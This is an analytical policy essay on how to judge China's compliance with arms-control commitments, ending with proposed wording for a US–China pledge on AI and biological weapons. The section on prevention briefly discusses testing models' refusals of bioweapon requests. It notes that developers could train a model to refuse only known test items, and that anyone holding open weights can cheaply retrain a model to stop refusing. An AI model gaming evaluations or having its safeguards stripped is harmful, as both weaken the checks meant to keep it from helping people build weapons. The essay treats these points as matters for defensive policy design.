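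For large nuclear tests, the yearly chance of detection is well above 20 per cent. The treaty's monitoring network detected all six tests that North Korea declared, as Robert Floyd, the head of the network's organisation, noted in a statement (quoted in Hansler and Atwood, 2026, *US accuses China of secret nuclear test*). A cheat could not count on hiding a large test in a cavity. According to the Arms Control Association, the US National Academies of Sciences warned that uncertainty about how well the cavity would muffle the explosion would be a "difficult technical challenge". China's clean record since 1996 therefore rules out a continuing programme of large tests almost completely.

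A clean record is weaker evidence against a single test. If one test in thirty years had a 90 per cent chance of being detected, a clean record would still leave a probability of about 9 per cent that China had carried one out. A single test would also be much less useful to a weapons designer than a series.

Violations are much harder to detect in biological research. Nobody knows the yearly chance of detection, but the Soviet programme gives a rough idea. The Soviet Union was secretly building up its biological weapons programme when the BWC took effect in 1975, and the programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments had suspicions, but they learned how large it was only when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. One such discovery in 14 years is about 7 per cent a year, though a single case is a poor basis for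 an estimate. A few military laboratories studying toxins would be far easier to hide, so 1 per cent a year may be a better estimate for China.

If cheating on the Biological Weapons Convention had a 1 per cent chance of being detected each year, the 42 years since China joined would lower the probability that it is cheating only from 50 per cent to about 40 per cent. This assumes that no cheating was detected in those years, which leaves out the American claim that China's old biological weapons programme lasted until the late 1980s.

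The official's starting opinion also matters much more in biology. If cheating has a 1 per cent chance of being detected each year, an official who starts out thinking there is a 20 per cent chance that China is cheating ends at about 16 per cent after 30 clean years. A suspicious colleague who starts at 80 per cent ends at about 75, so the two disagree nearly as much as before. If the annual chance of detection were 20 per cent, the suspicious colleague would end at about half of one per cent, and the two would nearly agree.

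### The *Yinhe* and false alarms

This arithmetic assumes that outsiders never accuse an honest state. Washington apparently did so in 1993 over the *Yinhe*, a ship it believed was carrying chemical-weapon ingredients to Iran, including thiodiglycol and thionyl chloride. John Tkacik, then a China analyst at the State Department, recalled that he and his colleagues thought they had "solid gold intelligence" (oral history in van Heijst 2018, *Spy vs. Spy*).

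American officials waited for the ship to leave China before they raised the matter, because the CIA feared that the Chinese would remove the evidence. Customs officers in Singapore found the suspect container on the ship's manifest but could not open it, because the crew had stacked the containers too tightly. When the ship reached the Saudi port of Dammam, the inspectors opened that container first and found toys and ballpoint pens. They then looked through the rest of the cargo.

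The State Department admitted that the search of about 600 containers had "revealed no evidence" of the chemicals, the Los Angeles Times reported in *No Chemicals on Chinese Vessel, State Dept. Says*. Some officials privately insisted that the chemicals had been aboard and that someone had unloaded or dumped them on the way. The Chinese shipping line called this "absolutely impossible", according to the South China Morning Post's *Legal action threat over Yinhe search*. Tkacik said American officers watched the ship throughout its twelve hours in Jakarta, so the crew is unlikely to have unloaded the chemicals there, though the officers could not watch the ship at sea.

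The following year Hua Di, a former Chinese missile engineer working at Stanford, offered another explanation. His sources in China told him that the chemicals were on the original loading list but that Chinese customs had forbidden their export, according to the Stanford University News Service's *U.S. caught in its own game playing on arms control, scholar says*. If so, the American report correctly described what a company had planned to ship but was out of date. This would explain both the analysts' confidence and the ballpoint pens, but it depends on unnamed sources. Tkacik never found out whether the Chinese had deliberately misled American intelligence or the Americans had just been unlucky, though Hua denied that it was a trap.

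The Los Angeles Times' *China Asks U.S. Apology, Damages for Search of Ship* reported that Beijing demanded a public apology and $13 million in damages. Tkacik recalled that Chinese officials kept citing the affair, which weakened later American accusations. Robert Gates, a former CIA director, worried at the time that it would make American officials "super-cautious", and a cautious government may miss or excuse real breaches.

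False alarms make an accusation much weaker evidence of cheating, but they do not change the strength of a clean record as evidence of honesty, provided that honest states and cheats suffer them equally often. Suppose outsiders have a 5 per cent chance each year of catching a cheat, and a 2 per cent chance each year of wrongly accusing any state. Over 30 years, an honest state would have a 45 per cent chance of being accused at least once, and a cheat an 88 per cent chance. Learning that a state has been accused at least once should therefore raise the probability that it is cheating from 50 per cent to about 66 per cent. If outsiders have only a 1 per cent chance each year of catching a cheat, as may be the case in biology, the probability of cheating should rise only to about 57 per cent.

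The 2 per cent figure is invented, and nobody can measure the real one, because outsiders have been able to check so few accusations. The details of a real accusation can also make it stronger or weaker evidence than the average one. The charge about the 2020 explosion includes a magnitude and a time, which seismologists can at least examine, while the American "concerns" about toxin research give outsiders much less to check.

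Inspection can protect the accused as well, since the search of the *Yinhe* cleared China when Jiang Zemin's personal assurance had not.

### How China behaves where inspectors can look

China's record under the Chemical Weapons Convention is a useful comparison because biology and chemistry pose similar problems. Every member must declare relevant chemicals and plants each year, as the OPCW, which runs the inspections, explains in its note *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026). Inspectors can then compare the declarations with what they find. China has accepted hundreds of these inspections.

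The visits have not removed every doubt. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* reports that in 2022 the United States could not conclude whether China had fully met its obligations, because Chinese scientists were studying toxins and drug-based agents with possible military uses. In 2025 The Washington Times reported that the State Department now thought China appeared to be violating the convention through such work. The newspaper has overstated the department's findings on Chinese biology before, so its wording here may also be too strong.

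These doubts concern research, where purpose matters most and inspectors are weakest. Routine inspections in China also do not track cargo after it leaves the country. Yuan records that in May 1997, a month after the convention took effect, Washington sanctioned two Chinese companies, a Hong Kong company and five Chinese individuals for helping Iran's chemical weapons programme. The convention covers "a very large industrial domain", as the Carnegie Endowment's *China's Progress on Proliferation* (2001) notes, so no inspectorate could visit every plant often.

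Under nuclear safeguards, the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects civilian nuclear material to check that it does not end up in weapons. China is a recognised nuclear power, so it need not open its weapons plants to inspectors. The test of its conduct is whether it sells nuclear goods only to places that inspectors can enter.

China's early record was poor. In 1983 it secretly agreed to supply Algeria with a reactor. The deal came to light only in 1991, and Algeria accepted safeguards on the reactor the next year. After China joined the NPT in 1992, Chinese ring magnets went to a laboratory in Pakistan that was outside safeguards. In May 1996 Beijing promised not to help any facility outside safeguards. Within months, newspapers reported a CIA finding that a Chinese company had also sold Pakistan a special furnace and diagnostic equipment for uninspected nuclear sites. The State Department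 did not conclude that China had broken the new promise.

China's record then improved. By the early 2000s, Medeiros writes, its nuclear exports were few and under safeguards, though its missile aid to Pakistan and Iran continued. Yuan judged in 2001 that China had "by and large" complied with the nuclear and chemical treaties. But in early 2002 the director of central intelligence still could not rule out contacts between Chinese companies and Pakistan's nuclear weapons establishment.

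Inspectors deserve only part of the credit for this. China also accepted the aims of the nuclear treaty more readily than those of the MTCR, and it wanted American nuclear technology. But safeguards gave both governments a clear test to apply in disputes. They could tell whether a reactor was open to inspectors, but nobody could say as confidently whether a gyroscope was for a permitted missile. The Carnegie Endowment similarly noted that the missile promises were less clear because no treaty defined them.

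### Other governments without inspectors

The Soviet biological programme was much worse than anything outsiders have shown about China, and Moscow ran it while it was one of the three governments that received other states' BWC ratifications. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat. Some respected Western scientists found this believable, and outsiders could not disprove it until they could investigate in the city after the Soviet collapse.

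From 1988 the Soviet government accepted American inspectors at its missile bases under a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and by 1991 it had destroyed more than 1,800 missiles. It was still running its biological weapons programme for most of that time, so it complied with an inspected treaty while cheating on an uninspected one. Inspection was not the only difference, because missiles are much easier to count than microbes. Still, the case shows that a government's good conduct under inspection is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. For the same reason, China's 701 chemical inspections are weak evidence that it keeps its commitments on biological weapons.

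China's halt to large nuclear tests has lasted ten times as long as the Soviet Union's halt to testing. The Soviet Union stopped in 1958 along with the United States and Britain, then openly resumed with a large series of explosions in September 1961.

China has not missed a biological declaration since 1989, so it also looks reliable beside several governments that have promised to send yearly data on their armed forces under the Vienna Document. Russia has sent none since December 2021, Armenia none since December 2019, the Kyrgyz Republic none since 2014 and Uzbekistan none since 2003, according to the U.S. State Department. But these governments' failures are easier to see, because a missing form is obvious to everyone and an incomplete one may not be.

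### Which faults are China's own

Outsiders would have doubts about any government whose laboratories and test tunnels nobody may visit. This lack of access largely explains both the uncertainty over very small tests and toxin research and the dependence on American intelligence. Even an honest China could not prove that it had no secret laboratory.

China has added to this uncertainty by withholding seismic data and its biological declarations from the public, and by avoiding meetings about its biological work. It also announced some of its narrowest readings of the missile promises only after Washington had complained about shipments. It could have announced those readings when it made the promises, which would not have required an inspector.

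Washington's own conduct was not always better, as its sale of fighters to Taiwan showed. Governments often read loose political promises to suit themselves.

Inspection would have fixed only some of these problems. Inspectors at Sargodha air base in Pakistan could have opened the crates and counted the M-11s, but Beijing and Washington would still have disagreed about whether China had promised not to send them.

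## Wording and judging a US–China pledge on AI and biological weapons

Washington and Beijing argued for years over whether China's missile promises covered the M-11. They could avoid a similar argument over AI and biological weapons by settling the wording of a pledge before they sign it. They still can, because neither government appears to have announced such a pledge as of 4 December 2026. The Shenzhen understanding, as Bessent described it, concerned military decisions and did not mention biology. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne.

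### The talks so far

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an official dialogue on AI. Bessent said at the time that the two governments would set up a "protocol", particularly "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models", according to The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*. Non-state actors are terrorists, criminals and anyone else who doesn't act for a government.

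In September Bessent and China's vice premier, He Lifeng, agreed on a formal dialogue and an "incident line", and the two presidents endorsed both at the White House days later. The two governments' accounts, printed together in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026), match closely, except that the White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and Beijing calls them the "AI Dialogue". Neither account defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is also unclear what each side would tell the other. For example, if an American company caught a customer using its model to design a pathogen, nothing published so far covers whether officials should warn Beijing.

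Biological weapons have been only a peripheral topic in these talks. *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, in the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak, paraphrases Bessent as saying that future discussions could cover the spread of biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors. When Bessent listed the leading dangers on CNBC, he named uncontrollable agents and non-state actors but not biology, according to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*.

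In November he said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). American AI companies already test their models for biological misuse, so this is probably the easiest way to bring biological weapons into the talks. A treaty is much less likely. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

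People outside government have agreed on more. In February 2026, after a series of unofficial talks, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA) published their *Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity and Responsible AI-Biotechnology Innovation*. CACDA is formally non-governmental but has close ties to China's foreign ministry. The two groups call for technical safeguards on AI tools for biology, common standards for overseeing dual-use research, and a requirement that companies selling synthetic DNA screen both orders and customers. They also agree that nobody should ever create "mirror life", meaning organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural ones.

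The statement is about non-state actors and does not mention state weapons programmes. CACDA would probably not have signed it against the foreign ministry's wishes, so it gives some idea of what Beijing might accept. The two groups want the screening rules to be "aligned with respective domestic laws and practices", which would let each country decide how strict to be.

Trump's proposal at the UN in September 2025 was more ambitious. He wanted an AI system that every country could trust to verify compliance with the BWC, but he did not explain how it would work. Software could compare a country's yearly declarations with its scientific papers, patents and equipment purchases, then flag gaps for human analysts. This might catch omissions such as China's marine toxin research. It would not reveal why scientists were studying a toxin, and it would have little data on a laboratory that published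 nothing. Members would also have to agree on who built the system and chose its data. Beijing and Washington would hardly accept a model built by the other country's companies as neutral.

### Restraint and prevention

A pledge on AI and biological weapons could contain one or both of two promises. In a restraint pledge, each government would promise not to use AI to make biological weapons. In a prevention pledge, each would promise to keep AI from helping anyone else make them.

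A restraint pledge would add almost nothing to existing law, because the Biological Weapons Convention already bans developing biological weapons by any method, including with AI. The pledge would also be at least as hard to check as the convention, because scientists can do design work on a computer in an ordinary office before anyone grows a microbe.

A prevention pledge would fill a gap. Article III of the BWC forbids members to pass biological weapons to anyone, but its ban on helping others to make them mentions only states and international organisations. In 2004 the UN Security Council's Resolution 1540 required every state to outlaw such weapons for non-state actors. Neither text specifies what a government should do about an AI model that answers a terrorist's questions about making biological weapons.

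Each government would also have a selfish reason to keep a prevention pledge. If a terrorist started an epidemic with a home-made virus, it could reach both countries, whichever country's model had helped. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their models (the numbers a computer needs to run them), so anyone can download one, including someone who wants to attack China. Chinese safeguards would therefore protect China even if Washington did nothing, though less well than if both countries acted. By contrast, a restraint pledge would benefit Washington only if Beijing kept it.

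The two countries' interests don't match perfectly, because each government would be tempted to leave safeguards to the other's companies. A company pays for its own safeguards, but the whole world benefits from them. Safeguards can also annoy honest biologists, because a cautious model may refuse their questions, so a company that neglects safeguards might win customers.

Outsiders could observe much more of a prevention pledge, because they can test the models. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, cite an evaluation which found that Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, refused requests for help with biological weapons less reliably than American models. Anyone who downloads the weights can repeat such a test without Beijing's permission. Outsiders can also read China's published rules. MacCarthy and Schonander mention new guidance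 from a Chinese technical committee that publicly assessed the weaknesses of Chinese models. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment took the guidance as a sign that China is taking AI risks more seriously.

Such tests can show a change quickly. If a model answers 20 of 200 dangerous requests and its successor answers 4 of another 200 that are equally difficult, the drop is unlikely to be luck. The testers would have to keep their requests secret, because otherwise the company could train the model to refuse only those.

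But a model that refuses is not necessarily safe. Anyone with the weights can retrain a model to stop refusing, often cheaply. Companies can make this harder by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, or avoid the problem by not publishing the weights of their most capable models. Specialised protein-design programs usually don't hold conversations, so there may be nothing for them to refuse. And a test of a public model can't show what a military laboratory runs on its own computers.

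### A one-sentence pledge and its loopholes

The simplest restraint pledge would be a single sentence:

> The United States and China will not use AI to make biological weapons.

Diplomats could probably agree on this in an afternoon, but it has most of the faults of China's earlier promises. The word "make" is too narrow, because a scientist could design a weapon and claim to have made nothing. The choice between "AI" and "super intelligence" could matter too. A pledge on "super intelligence" might cover only the most advanced general models and miss the small, specialised programs that biologists use. A better sentence would be:

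> Neither country will use any AI system, general or specialised, to design, develop, produce or acquire anything that Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention prohibits.

The reference to Article I also prevents anyone from arguing that the pledge replaced the convention with something weaker. Both governments would give up little by accepting this version, since the convention already binds them. Washington might have to drop the president's preferred name for the technology.

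**Defence research.** Article I allows work for protective purposes, so either army could use AI to make a toxin deadlier and call the work defensive. The drafters could close this loophole by banning certain acts outright:

> Neither country will use AI to make a pathogen or toxin more lethal, more contagious or harder to treat, whatever the purpose.

American biodefence scientists and Chinese military scientists would both lose one way of preparing for an enemy's weapon. They could not, for example, use AI to design a drug-resistant bacterium and then check whether a new antibiotic killed it. The clause might also ban useful medical research that modifies viruses to attack tumours or carry genes into cells. Negotiators could protect that research by limiting the ban to a list of dangerous agents, but an AI system might then design something that wasn't on the list. Washington might well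 refuse the clause. A weaker version would allow the banned experiments if a government announced them beforehand.

**Existing work.** Beijing tried in 2001 to exempt old missile contracts from its new pledge, so the text should rule this out:

> These commitments also cover work that began, or that either government funded or agreed to, before the date of this statement.

Both governments would have to search their own programmes for anything the pledge forbids. The US search would include secret projects that few officials know about. The US government might also owe money to universities and companies whose contracts it cancelled. China's civilian negotiators would need the army's cooperation, which only Xi could guarantee.

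**Undeclared army institutes.** China could describe its military doctors' work on toxins as medical and leave it out of its biological declarations. The pledge could require a list that makes no exception for medicine:

> Each year, each country will publish the name, location and subjects of every government institute, military or civilian, that uses AI to study the agents on an agreed list.

American intelligence agencies would object, because the list could show which diseases they fear most and where the government studies them. Beijing would probably find the clause even harder to accept, since it doesn't publish the declarations it already makes. No inspector would check the list, but outsiders could still catch some omissions, for example through a scientific paper from an unlisted institute.

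**Companies.** The draft so far covers only the two governments. The word "knowingly" in the 2015 hacking promise let leaders plead ignorance, so the new text should leave it out and require action:

> Each country will outlaw such work by companies and individuals under its jurisdiction, act to prevent it, and investigate credible reports of it.

American law already makes it a crime to develop biological weapons, but a president can't impose safeguards on AI companies just by signing a statement with Xi. He would need Congress or an existing legal power. Trump has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, according to VOA, though he has also reportedly said that he and Xi both want regulations (Mint, citing Fox News). Beijing can give its companies orders more easily, so by accepting the clause it would mainly give up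 the excuse that a company acted on its own. No government can stop every crime, so if a Chinese company broke the rule and Beijing promptly punished it, Washington should count that as keeping the pledge.

**Other disputes.** Some Chinese officials held that American arms sales to Taiwan released China from its missile promises. Another clause could separate the pledge from such quarrels:

> These commitments do not depend on trade, export controls, arms sales or any other dispute. Either country may withdraw after six months' public notice.

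A notice period for withdrawal would take away one of Beijing's ways of putting pressure on Washington over Taiwan and computer chips. It would also give each country warning before the other left the pledge. Washington could no longer threaten to suspend the pledge at once if China misbehaved elsewhere, but that threat would be worth little, because the United States renounced biological weapons in 1969 without asking for anything in return and the Biological Weapons Convention would still bind both countries after a withdrawal.

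Trump and Xi could sign the improved first sentence in Miami, but their armies and intelligence agencies would need months to agree on the rest. It would be a bad sign if Beijing refused to cover existing work, because a government with no forbidden projects would have nothing to stop. A refusal to publish the list of institutes would be less revealing, since Washington might refuse too.

### What to watch in the first two years

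Two years without a discovered violation would be almost no evidence that China was keeping a restraint pledge. If a hidden programme has a 1 per cent chance of being discovered each year, two such years would lower an estimated 50 per cent chance of cheating only to 49.5 per cent. An official should therefore concentrate on what China does in public, most of which concerns prevention.

| What to watch | Counts for China | Counts against China |
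|---|---|---|
| The text | Beijing publishes the same words as Washington | Only Washington describes the promise |
| Rules for AI companies | A binding duty to test models for biological misuse, with penalties that Beijing enforces | No rule after two years, or one that exempts models with published weights |
| New Chinese models | Fewer dangerous answers, and safeguards that are harder to remove | As many dangerous answers as before |
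| Sellers of synthetic DNA | A law requiring them to screen orders and customers | Sellers fill testers' orders for dangerous sequences |
| Biological declarations | Military medical institutes appear in them | Papers on toxins come from institutes that China hasn't listed |
| Meetings | Chinese officials attend and answer specific questions | Missed meetings, or replies only about American laboratories |
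| The incident channel | Beijing reports a real attempt at misuse | Washington learns of a serious Chinese case from the press |

China took 21 months to publish the missile export controls it promised in 2000, so two years is a fair deadline for a new rule. In an invented example, a government that takes the prevention pledge seriously has an 80 per cent chance of issuing a binding rule within that time, and one that doesn't has a 30 per cent chance. An official who was initially 50 per cent confident that Beijing was serious should become about 73 per cent confident if the rule appeared, and about 22 per cent confident if it didn't. A public act can therefore be more informative than decades of silence about secret laboratories.

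A new Chinese rule would not prove that the pledge caused it, because China has regulated generative AI since 2023 and might have added biological tests anyway. The cause matters when judging whether the pledge was worth negotiating, but not whether China kept it.

Some evidence would be ambiguous. If Chinese military institutes published fewer papers on toxins, for example, they might have stopped the research or made it secret. An American accusation would deserve more weight if it named a laboratory and a date that others could check.

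Beijing will be watching Washington too. On 3 December 2026 the White House met six companies that had signed its voluntary AI accord, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they agreed to hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by the end of the year and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. The published summary covers keeping models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways but doesn't mention biology, so Chinese negotiators could reasonably ask whether the auditors will also check for biological misuse.

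### Beijing's reasons to doubt American promises

Three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that officials in Beijing blame divisions within the administration for the latest restrictions. If the officials are right, they have reason to question how far a promise from Trump would bind his own departments. Analysts expect shifting politics in Washington to strain relations further, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026).

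China also has older reasons for doubt. The United States sold F-16s to Taiwan despite the 1982 communiqué and ended the talks on inspections under the BWC in 2001. In 2018 it left the nuclear agreement with Iran, to which China was also a party, although international inspectors had reported that Iran was complying. A pledge on AI and biological weapons would be politically binding at most, so the next president could drop it without asking Congress.

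Beijing might also suspect that Washington would use the pledge against Chinese companies. The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead. If American testers announced that a Chinese model had failed a biological safety test, Chinese officials would wonder whether the purpose was to protect the public or to keep a competitor out of the market. They would probably also remember the *Yinhe*, a Chinese ship that the United States wrongly accused in 1993 of carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran.

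The testing would also be lopsided, because Americans can download many Chinese models, but the leading American companies keep their best models on their own computers and do not offer them in China. Washington could address this by letting Chinese experts test American models under supervision, though American companies would fear that the experts might learn how to copy the models. Testers from a third country could examine both countries' models instead. China's foreign ministry wants the UN to have a central role in governing AI, which might make such testers attractive to Beijing but harder for Trump to accept.

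### The arguments over signing

A sceptic could call the pledge worthless because even a government that planned to break it would sign, since refusing to promise not to make biological weapons would look terrible. Signing the one-sentence version would therefore be little evidence of honesty. A government already violating the BWC would not stop because of a weaker promise on the same subject.

This is a good argument against a restraint pledge on its own. It is less convincing against a prevention pledge, which would require Beijing to issue rules and Chinese companies to change their models, and outsiders could see whether they did. Precise wording also seems to have worked in the 1994 missile statement, though China received sanctions relief in return and knew that American intelligence was watching. That precedent is therefore more encouraging for safeguards that outsiders can see than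 for secret research.

A more serious worry is that the pledge could make Americans feel safer than they are. The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme after the United States had given up its own and both had signed the BWC. An administration that celebrated a deal with Xi might spend less on vaccines and disease monitoring, or put less pressure on AI companies. It might also hold back evidence of cheating to protect the agreement, much as the Clinton administration seems to have delayed its finding on the M-11s.

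Chinese promises have not usually led the United States to weaken its defenses. American military planners ignore China's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, and the State Department has questioned China's biological work for decades. Vaccines and disease monitoring are also needed against natural epidemics and terrorists, so a pledge by China would be a poor reason to cut them. The more likely harm is that American officials would delay accusing China of a violation. Congress could reduce that risk by requiring the intelligence agencies to report every year on whether China is keeping the pledge, whatever the state of relations with Beijing.

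Supporters can reply that a pledge would help officials at home, since a Chinese regulator who wanted a company to delay a risky model could cite Xi's commitment and an American official could cite Trump's. The pledge could also give the incident channel a clear task. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, doubted that either government could easily convince the other that an attack by runaway AI agents was not deliberate. A strange outbreak could cause the same suspicion, and officials who had already discussed biological misuse would be better prepared to handle it.

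Many of these benefits could come from talks without a pledge. NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit* urged the two presidents in September to start work on AI and biological weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander also want official talks on biological misuse, but they think the talks should first build a common understanding of the dangers and possible countermeasures, rather than negotiate specific outcomes. Experts could compare testing methods next month, while lawyers might take a year to define defensive research.

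Even comparing tests carries some risk. Testers need to know the right answers to judge whether a model's answers would help someone make a weapon, and a full set of right answers would help a weapons maker. The two governments could share their methods and overall scores while keeping the questions and answers secret. They could do this without signing anything, but a published pledge would commit them to a task and a deadline, and outsiders could see if they missed the deadline.
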